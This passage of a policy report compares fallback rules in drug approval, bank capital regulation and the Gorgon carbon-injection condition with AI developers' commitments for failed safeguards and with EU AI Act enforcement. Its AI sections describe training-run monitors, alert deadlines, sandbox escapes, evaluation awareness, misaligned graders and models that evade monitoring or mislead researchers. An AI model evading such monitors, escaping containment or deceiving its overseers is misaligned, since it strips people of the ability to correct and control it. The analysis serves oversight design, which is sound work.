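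Three of the 90 indications, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain, while 41 produced none and four shortened patients' lives. About 30,400 people, or 17 percent, took a drug for an indication that later left the market, and in 2020 the proportion was 26 percent. Medicare spent an estimated $2.9 billion extra on those indications. The estimates are approximate because they come from a model that combines trial results with insurance claims and counts no gain where survival data are missing. Still, they show that waiting for proof would have harmed patients, mainly those who needed one of the few very good drugs.

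Cancer drugs without a survival benefit also tend to keep provisional approval longer. Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer indications without a survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16.3 months for those with one. Data in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* show a similar pattern among converted cancer drugs generally, with a median time to conversion of 2.15 years if the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.70 years if it did not. Clear results may take less time to collect and review, but companies also have more reason to submit results quickly when they are good than when they expect them to be bad.

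### Makena and the 2022 reform

FDA has largely relied on companies to withdraw a product voluntarily when its confirmatory trial fails, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, contested the withdrawal.

FDA approved Makena in 2011 for women pregnant with one baby who had previously given birth prematurely. According to an FDA document from the withdrawal proceedings, the approval relied mainly on one trial, and the approval letter required the company to complete a second trial, PROLONG. PROLONG did not show a clinical benefit, and FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena* reports that the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and that FDA made its final decision to withdraw approval on 6 April 2023. From that day, nobody could lawfully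 distribute Makena or its generic versions in interstate commerce.

The drug had been on the market for about twelve years. For more than two of those years, it could still be sold even though the required trial had failed and the regulator had formally proposed withdrawing it. A hearing is reasonable, because a single negative trial can be as misleading as a single positive one. But the procedure was weak because it let the company keep its approval until the dispute ended, which gave the company an interest in prolonging the dispute even if it expected to lose.

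Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It was concerned that some companies had not finished a trial protocol or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The amended law contains several new provisions:

- FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards.
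- FDA can specify conditions for the trial, including enrolment targets, milestones and a target date for completion.
- The company must report its progress at least every 180 days, and FDA must publish the reports.
- FDA can use faster withdrawal procedures, including against a company that fails to conduct the trial with due diligence.

The last provision, set out in vLex's *21 U.S.C. § 356 Expedited Approval of Drugs*, lets FDA act on a missing trial without first showing that the drug is ineffective, so a company can no longer protect its approval by not doing the trial.

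The law lets FDA decide when to require an early start: it "may require, as appropriate" a trial to be under way. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, FDA said it generally intends to require this, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Whether a trial counts as "underway" depends partly on patient recruitment, the number of active trial sites and the nature of the disease, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*.

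None of the cohorts can show whether the reform has worked, because nearly all the drugs they follow were approved before it. The idea behind it is still sound, because a drug company with a trial under way has already begun to produce the evidence that could end its approval. California's regulators, by contrast, won approval in Los Angeles by promising to write the fallback later.

### Bank capital ratios

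American bank regulators have had a mandatory fallback since 1991. They were slow to act against failing banks during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and the public deposit insurance fund paid for the delay. Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", rules that require regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owns and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund.

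Regulators measure capital in several ways. The leverage ratio divides core capital, known as Tier 1 and consisting mainly of the owners' equity, by the bank's total assets. The Tier 1 risk-based ratio divides the same capital by assets weighted for risk, so that a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. The total risk-based ratio adds weaker forms of capital to Tier 1. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the thresholds then in force:

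| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | |

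A bank must pass all three tests to count as adequately capitalized, so a single low ratio puts it in a lower category. An undercapitalized bank must produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators can also demand that it dismiss directors and managers who cannot help. They generally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. In theory, this protects the insurance fund completely, because a bank that closes with equity worth 2 percent of its assets can still pay everyone it owes.

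The financial crisis was the first serious test of the rules. GAO found that between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures caused losses to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering those categories, with a median loss of 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' condition before failure, GAO estimated that the rules reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

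A loss of more than a quarter of a bank's assets is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires closure while some equity remains. Part of the loss probably arose late, since property prices were falling and buyers pay little for a failed bank's loans. But reported capital must also have been far too high at many banks. Reported capital does not fall until a bank records its losses, and its loans can go bad well before that. At the end of 2007, loans in arrears and other problem assets made up 3.18 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.00 percent at their healthy peers. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Of the 270 banks that failed after corrective action, nearly half had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

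Regulators often knew about the trouble much earlier. Of the 252 failed banks GAO reviewed, regulators had put 82.5 percent on a watch or review list within the two years before failure. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Regulators had the authority to intervene during that period, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the mandatory rules applied. A mandatory trigger was useful because regulators had done so little when action was optional, but this trigger was tied to capital, which was the wrong measure.

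GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It tested a model that combined loan quality with earnings, liquidity and other indicators. For early 2008, the model's average estimated risk of failure within a year was about 20 percent for banks that later failed without hitting a capital trigger, and about 3 percent for healthy banks. The model would have been a much better warning than capital alone. But an early trigger is difficult to make mandatory because, if the estimates were accurate, four out of five banks with a 20 percent risk would survive the year, and many of their owners would object to harsh measures.

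Some evidence suggests that earlier action helps. In a later study of credit unions, which have similar rules, GAO found that those that survived were more likely than those that failed to have faced corrective action before their capital fell very low. Institutions that regulators catch early may have been healthier to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that the action saved them.

In American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, the Federal Reserve's director of banking supervision accepts the criticism that the capital triggers lag and that the rules do not prevent costs to the fund, but defends them as a way to close hopeless banks consistently and on time. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day rule gives buyers time to examine a failing bank, which raises their bids, and that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the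 thresholds. GAO's loss figures cannot measure the benefit of this extra capital, because banks that avoided failure this way do not appear in them.

Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category and had not triggered the rules when it failed on 10 March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its long-term bonds, but it could leave most of these losses out of its regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. When depositors learned that the bank needed money, they withdrew about $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning. GAO had described a similar weakness in 2011. The 25 banks that failed outside the capital rules seemed to have had more capital than the others but fewer liquid assets or less stable funding. Those banks were mostly small, with median assets of $372 million, compared with about $200 billion at Silicon Valley Bank. A procedure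 that allows 90 days for closure is of little use when a large bank can collapse in two days.

### The Gorgon injection condition

Chevron runs the Gorgon plant, and owns 47 percent of it. The plant liquefies natural gas from beneath the sea off north-western Australia for export. The gas contains carbon dioxide, which Chevron has to remove before liquefying it. Western Australia approved the plant on condition that the operator inject most of this carbon dioxide underground instead of venting it into the air. The Western Australian government's *Gorgon carbon dioxide injection project* gives a planned injection rate of 3.3 to 4 million tonnes a year, into a rock formation more than two kilometres deep.

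The condition quoted by Energy News Bulletin requires Chevron to use "all practicable means" to inject all the reservoir carbon dioxide, and to inject at least 80 percent of what it would otherwise vent, calculated as a five-year rolling average from 18 July 2016. The clear number and date left little room for argument about whether Chevron had met the condition.

Injection started in August 2019, three years late. Chevron could then have reached 80 percent by July 2021 only if, in the last two years, the plant had removed at least four-fifths of the whole period's carbon dioxide and injected all of it. Instead, the system worked at just over half of its promised capacity in its first full year, with sand clogging the equipment and a regulator limiting the injection rate, according to RenewEconomy's *Australia’s only large-scale CCS project operated at half-capacity in first full year*.

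In November 2021 Chevron announced that it would buy more than 5 million greenhouse gas offsets, which are certificates for emissions that someone else has avoided or removed. It had stored about 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by then, according to Energy Connects' *Chevron to Use Offsets After Australian Carbon Capture Struggles*. The final number of offsets was 5.23 million. If each covers one tonne, Chevron had injected at most about half of what the condition required, or roughly 41 percent of the reservoir carbon dioxide. Chevron also agreed to invest A$40 million in lower-carbon projects in the state, according to Petroleum Australia's *Chevron completes acquisition and surrender of greenhouse gas offsets*.

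The state's environment department issued a notice of non-compliance without a fine (Energy News Bulletin, *Chevron hit with penalty-free non-compliance notice by WA govt*). The Conservation Council of Western Australia, a local environmental group, wanted the state to shut the plant until the injection system worked fully, but the state let Chevron make up the shortfall with offsets. These would have cost up to A$200 million, according to the Geraldton Guardian's *Chevron to lay out millions for more credits*. Chevron Australia made a profit of about A$3.3 billion in 2021. The comparison is rough, because Chevron has other projects in Australia and partners in this one, but the offsets clearly did not threaten the business. At that price, they cost at most A$38 a tonne. If repairing the injection system costs more than that per extra tonne stored, a company that cares only about cost will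 keep buying offsets.

The shortfall continued in the financial year 2021–22, when the project injected 1.65 million of the 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide it produced, or 33 percent, according to PE Media Network's *Gorgon injected a third of carbon dioxide last year*. It would have needed to inject another 2.35 million tonnes to reach 80 percent for that year alone. Chevron partly blamed limits on injection rates that ended in late 2021. Yet performance later fell further below the target, according to an Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis study covered in late 2024 by Rigzone's *Gorgon CCS in Australia Falls Further from Declared Target*. The *Gorgon Five year Environmental Performance Report* (2025) still includes a section on the reasons for the gap between the volumes extracted and injected.

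Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority has since recommended changing the condition, in *Gorgon Gas Development and Jansz Feed Gas Pipeline*. The new condition would call for injection of all reservoir carbon dioxide where practicable, require all measures needed to reach 80 percent, and have the operator offset everything it does not inject. At the 2021–22 rate, Chevron would have to offset 3.35 million tonnes a year instead of 2.35 million. This would give it a stronger reason to repair the system, but it could still operate the plant indefinitely without repairing it.

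### Delay, measurement and repair

A quick response is of limited use if the trigger comes late. Bank regulators had 90 days to close a critically undercapitalized bank, whereas the FDA took more than two years to remove Makena after proposing to do so. The faster bank procedure still did not protect the insurance fund, because most of the delay came earlier, while loans were going bad but reported capital had not yet fallen. The Gorgon condition also built in a delay, because the operator could inject nothing for three years and not be in breach until the first five-year period ended.

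A long averaging period is useful because a new plant may have a bad year for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The state could have kept it and added an earlier trigger for a missed milestone, such as a failure to start injecting within a year. The FDA's new power to act on stalled trials works this way. A missed milestone is easier to verify than the failure of a technology, and the trigger takes effect when the operator has less to lose by stopping.

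In all three schemes, the party that stood to lose supplied the measurement. Drug companies run the confirmatory trials, banks file the reports from which regulators calculate their ratios, and Chevron reports how much carbon dioxide it injects. In Los Angeles, the evidence came from public air monitors. Self-reporting affected the three schemes differently. A drug company can't easily disguise the result of a well-designed trial, but it can postpone the trial or choose an easier measure of success. A bank has more freedom to judge when a loan has gone bad. Chevron's figures plainly showed the shortfall, but the state responded to them weakly.

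An AI developer that reports on its own safety technique is more like the bank. It chooses many of the tests and interprets the results, and a problem may exist long before it affects the number that the trigger depends on. The banking record suggests that outside inspectors are not enough, since examiners had identified most of the failing banks well in advance but also needed a rule requiring action on their findings.

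None of the fallbacks repaired the harm already done. When a cancer drug loses its approval, future patients no longer receive it for that use, but earlier patients have already lost time and the chance to try something else. Closing a bank protects insured depositors by moving the loss to the insurance fund, which banks pay for through premiums. The carbon dioxide Gorgon released stays in the atmosphere, and the operator pays for reductions elsewhere.

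Of these arrangements, offsets come closest to true compensation, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. This holds only if the reductions are real and would not have happened anyway. AI safety cases mostly concern harms that cannot be offset this way. If a model has helped someone make a biological weapon, or has sabotaged the research its successors depend on, the developer cannot buy an equal amount of safety from another company. A payment could still give the developer a reason to act in time, but the fallback would also have to stop or restrict the system, as withdrawal does for a drug, and do so before the harm occurs.

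## Company documents: what AI developers say they will do if a safeguard fails

OpenAI's rules for a failing safeguard are spread over four documents and an announcement from August 2026. The oldest, the Preparedness Framework, was last updated in April 2025 and sets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI is rewriting it because its models are approaching or crossing those thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It supplements the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks when it announced the new framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, provides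 guidelines, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release.

The strictest promises in these documents concern training. Once customers are using a model, OpenAI mostly commits to investigating problems and updating its documentation.

### Evidence before the next stage

Several of OpenAI's rules are success-released, meaning they hold a model back until the company is satisfied with its safeguards. For example, the Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and also during development for a system that reaches "Critical" capability. OpenAI first put a model in the Critical category in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without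 a person guiding each step.

The September guidelines apply the same approach to training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In November OpenAI described two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

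How demanding such rules are depends on whom the developer has to convince. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The September guidelines are stricter. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), lists the reviewers as the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a separate veto, so the chief scientist cannot overrule a head of safety who wants to stop.

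Before these executives see the safety case, someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The dissent gives the reviewers a second account of the evidence, which a veto alone would not provide. But everyone involved works for the same company and may feel the same pressure to release a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.

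OpenAI's ban on internet access during training is also, in substance, a restriction that stays in place until the safety work succeeds. In November OpenAI wrote that it considers training frontier models "with no live internet access" the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Because the restriction applies from the start, nobody has to prove that alignment training has failed before it takes effect, and it limits the damage if a failure goes unnoticed. The condition for lifting it is weak because "the current state of alignment research" isn't a test result, and a company that wanted to restore access could reasonably claim that the research had improved.

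OpenAI's proposed industry-wide thresholds raise a similar problem, because someone must first determine where a model stands in relation to them. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

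OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator would be relying on a number supplied by the company it wanted to restrain, as bank regulators relied on the capital figures that banks reported. A developer could also make a model much more capable through better reasoning without its perplexity score reaching the threshold. InfoCom adds that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, how they would do so, and what role governments might play.

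### Rules that stop a training run

OpenAI has added several rules that take effect if a safeguard fails during a run, because requiring evidence before the run begins doesn't help much if that evidence later turns out to be wrong.

The simplest commitment is to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The monitoring system sends the alert to a person on call. Nobody has to prove that the model has misbehaved, or even decide to stop the run. Staff cannot keep the run going by doing nothing, unlike bank examiners, who watched weak banks for a median of 631 days before the banks failed. But acknowledging the alert is enough to prevent the automatic pause, so an engineer could do that in the first minute and spend the rest of the day looking for an innocent explanation while the model continued to train.

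The August rule covers that case for the most serious alerts. Help Net Security describes how the monitoring works:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
2. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions with tools, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards.
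3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising.
4. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, which have another 30 minutes to clear it or pause the activity.

This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 100 such alerts include five genuine ones, and staff can clear 80 of the 95 false ones within half an hour. They would pause activity for the other 20 alerts, stopping all five violations but pausing unnecessarily 15 times. If staff had to prove a violation before pausing, and could prove only two of the five in time, the other three would continue. OpenAI's rule can still fail if staff clear a genuine alert by mistake, which may be more likely after many false alarms.

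The two half-hour periods mean that a model could remain active for about an hour after a concern arises. In the debate example, the agent does in an hour roughly what a researcher does in half a day to a day. An hour's delay may be tolerable for research that staff can discard, but it is a long time if the model has broken into another organization's computers.

The monitoring rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. In August the company extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this figure. A company under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to monitor less, and the activity it stopped monitoring could not trigger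 an alert.

The August rule is much better suited to containment failures than to subtle alignment failures, because a model that reaches a forbidden server leaves a record of a specific act. A plausible but false answer to a research question doesn't cross a security boundary, so the rule might never apply, even if the answer misled the whole research team.

OpenAI has since added a faster rule for containment. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but the August rule allows staff about fifty times as long to decide whether to give that order. An automatic stop avoids this delay, but it is practical only for events that software can recognise without much doubt,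 such as an internet connection from a system that should have none.

### When a new problem undermines the safety case

One provision in the September guidelines nearly meets the definition of a fallback commitment. According to 华尔街见闻, the developer must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training runs if someone discovers a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, that could invalidate the safety case. The developer therefore has to act when the safety case loses support, even if the model has not yet done anything wrong.

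If a safety case relies on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and a security researcher finds a way out of it, this rule would require the developer to pause every run that depends on that sandbox. Under a rule that required harm or misconduct, the developer could continue until a model used the escape route. The rule also addresses the problem that layers of protection may fail together, because it pauses all the runs affected by a flaw in shared infrastructure.

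The guidelines are less precise about who decides whether a problem is serious enough. A clear hole in a sandbox is fairly easy to judge, but it is much harder to say whether an experiment that finds some deception in a related model "could invalidate" an argument about alignment training. The people responsible for the run may think the experiment irrelevant, and pausing several large runs would be expensive. The dissent could reduce disagreement if its author listed in advance the findings that would defeat each step of the safety case, since staff would then only have to compare a new finding with the list.

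The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and to set specific "blocking thresholds" for it. Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may behave well only during tests. A threshold lets a developer intervene when test results have become unreliable, without having to show that the model behaves badly elsewhere. Its usefulness depends on how well the developer can measure evaluation awareness.

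Critics want broader triggers. thezvi argues that a misalignment incident should count as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard prevents the attempt or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. This seems right for a technique meant to make models well behaved. If a sandbox blocks an attempted escape, containment has worked but alignment training has not, and a safety case that relied on both has lost part of its support. Intent is harder to verify than action, though, so a developer would need a written statement in the model's reasoning or some other record that outsiders could examine.

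### Undoing the effects of a misaligned model

Developers use models to produce training data and to grade other models' answers, so a misaligned model's faults can spread to other models, and pausing it does not undo this. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for training pipelines that make it easy to identify all downstream uses of a misaligned model and, where necessary, remove their effects, according to IT之家.

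Suppose a developer discovers in June that a model it has used as a grader since March rewards answers that sound confident but are false. With good records, it could find every model trained on those grades and retrain them from versions that predate March. Without them, it would have to discard everything produced since March or guess which models were affected. Tracing therefore makes a strong fallback practical, because the developer can repair only the affected models.

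The guidelines also recommend storing AI agents' transcripts in "write-once" accounts, where nobody can alter them later. This would protect the evidence from agents that might interfere with it, and help outside investigators, who otherwise could not be sure the records were complete.

Tracing only prepares for a fallback, and a complete commitment would also have to say what the repair is. Without that, a developer might identify ten models that learned from a faulty grader and then decide that retraining them was too expensive. Tracing also misses effects that no training pipeline records. If a research model has persuaded staff that a promising safety method doesn't work, they may abandon the method, and deleting the model's outputs will not reverse that decision.

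### After release

The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. OpenAI has extended its safety cases to training, which partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that such cases concentrate on deployment. But its promises about what happens after release remain much weaker.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it sufficiently. OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could trigger a fallback. For example, a developer could write that its justification fails if outsiders find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests.

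OpenAI's promised response to such a condition is weak. If it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined", it will update its Model Report, the document that records the risk assessment, "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment". The promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act and does not include restricting the model during the assessment.

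In the jailbreak example, OpenAI's incident response plan would require staff to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams would then investigate and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" the incident. The framework leaves the choice of measure to these teams, who might respond well by blocking the relevant requests within hours or withdrawing the model. The deadlines it mentions for incidents are for reports to the authorities. OpenAI could strengthen the framework considerably by specifying a measure for each condition it already has to write down.

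OpenAI also reviews at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception does not fit safeguards well, because users can learn to get round a filter while the model stays the same. The separate promise about an undermined justification might then still require an update, but only if OpenAI had already noticed the problem.

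OpenAI's framework is more cautious about capabilities than about safeguards. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. If it used the same standard for safeguards, it would have to act whenever it could no longer show that a safeguard worked. As it stands, a 30 percent chance that a model has reached a dangerous level of skill could put the model in a higher risk tier, while a 30 percent chance that its misuse filter has failed might not lead to a revised report.

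In the framework's "loss of control" category, capability thresholds and safeguard failures partly overlap. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A model that reaches these tiers has therefore defeated a safeguard, so an if-then rule based on them would work as a fallback for monitoring. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. They are also difficult to use as triggers, because a model that can evade detection may evade the test meant to place it in the higher tier.

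In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a broader promise that applies after approval, an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". This covers almost any failure, but the system keeps running during the reassessment, and leadership still decides what to do afterward.

### Who judges and who can change the rules

Google DeepMind also relies on internal review. Under its policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The policy's examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the alert concerns a model's capabilities, as is usual in such policies, this is more an if-then commitment than a fallback.

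Another weakness is that Google DeepMind's councils approve a response only after the alert has occurred, when the company may already have a valuable model and a release date. California, by contrast, had to submit its contingency measures before its clean-air plan used new technology. Waiting lets the councils fit the response to the actual problem, which is useful if nobody can predict the kind of failure. But the company has not committed to any particular measure in advance, so the councils could approve a mild one.

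Outsiders have begun to play a part at OpenAI. The early company policies that METR compared only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is to spend four months assessing four claims:

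- Training has not rewarded models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could be a step in a safety case, so a negative finding could trigger the pause that OpenAI's September guidelines require when a new problem undermines the argument. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may therefore learn of a failure that it cannot fully prove to the public.

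Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to follow competitors, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

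OpenAI publishes material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days after they take effect. If OpenAI weakened a fallback shortly before the fallback was due to take effect, the public might not learn of the change until after the company had relied on the weaker version. The board committee responsible for safety and security and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes. California, by contrast, needed the EPA's approval for a new clean-air plan.

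Penalties are the least developed part of these documents. OpenAI promises to draft and implement a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, but the plan would repair the breach without penalizing the company. The performance reviews in the September guidelines may influence individual managers, but they do not deter a company whose leadership wants the run to continue.

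The table compares the promises with the five parts of a fallback. "None" means that OpenAI's text contains no term for that part, and "none reported" means that accounts of the rule mention none.

| Document | Trigger | Judge | Measure | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, as summarized by OpenAI in 2025 | New evidence about safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Reassess the safeguards | None | None |
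| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI, May 2026 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined | OpenAI | Assess the risk and update the Model Report | None | None, but a remediation plan for breaches of the EU code |
| August 2026 alert rule, Help Net Security | Alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity | 30 minutes, unless the alert proves false | None reported |
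| September 2026 guidelines, unanswered alerts, IT之家 | Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Automatic | Pause the affected run | A set limit, length not reported | Performance reviews of senior managers |
| September 2026 guidelines, new problems, 华尔街见闻 | A problem that could invalidate the safety case | None reported | Activate the plan to pause all affected runs | Immediately | Performance reviews of senior managers |
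| *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026, 日本時事新聞 | Monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet | Automatic | Stop the work | Automatic | None reported |
| Google DeepMind policy, 2025 edition of the labs' plans | A model reaches an alert threshold | Internal governance councils | A response plan that the councils approve | None reported | None reported |

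## AI laws and audit schemes: who may check and who may compel

OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards have failed, and under its own rules it faces no outside penalty for breaking a promise about them. A law can provide an outside judge and a penalty, but their effect depends on the duty they enforce. A law might require a developer to publish a framework describing its safety policy, to follow that framework, or to have a fallback ready in case a safeguard fails. A company could meet the first two duties with a framework that contains no fallback.

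The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to commit to a specific fallback measure before approval. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary when its risks become unacceptable, but they can decide at the time what to do.

| Regime | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Have a fallback? |
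|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No framework required, but the developer must mitigate systemic risks | No |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | A summary where necessary; the full text goes to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Partly, through a general promise to mitigate, restrict or withdraw |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
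| White House Accord, voluntary | No | No framework required | No, only a promise to remedy "issues" |

### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers must show that they meet these duties, either by signing the Code of Practice or in some other way.

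Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. It must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a policy that a developer could adopt. The developer repeats its full risk assessment if its judgment that the risk is acceptable changes materially, or if the "underlying assumptions" of that judgment do. In the debate example, evidence that the model was holding back arguments would count as such a change, even if the model had not yet done any harm. The developer also applies a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the developer is, so a case that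 rests on an unproven technique should need a wide margin.

Under the Code, the developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk has become unacceptable, and the Code sets no specific number of days for acting on that judgment. The company in the debate example might comply by switching off the agent copy, or by deciding that more training and closer monitoring had made the risk acceptable again.

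The European Commission can challenge such a decision. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which give it four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
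3. It can request that the developer comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a request. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It doesn't have to prove that a safeguard has failed, which matters for techniques whose failure is hard to prove. If the developer's own researchers suspected that debate training had failed but could not prove it, their internal documents might be enough to support a concern, though the Commission would still have to know what to ask for.

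The Act also lets the Commission make a fallback binding. Before requesting measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. A developer could offer a complete fallback, with a trigger and a deadline, and would face legal consequences for breaking it once it was binding, whereas the Los Angeles dispute ended in letters of intent. But developers do not have to offer commitments, and the dialogue would normally begin only after the Commission had become worried.

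These powers work better on a model on sale in Europe than on one still in training. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop the developer from using it for its own research in California. The Code covers development and internal use, so a signatory would have to assess the risks of both, but the Act does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run abroad.

### California and New York

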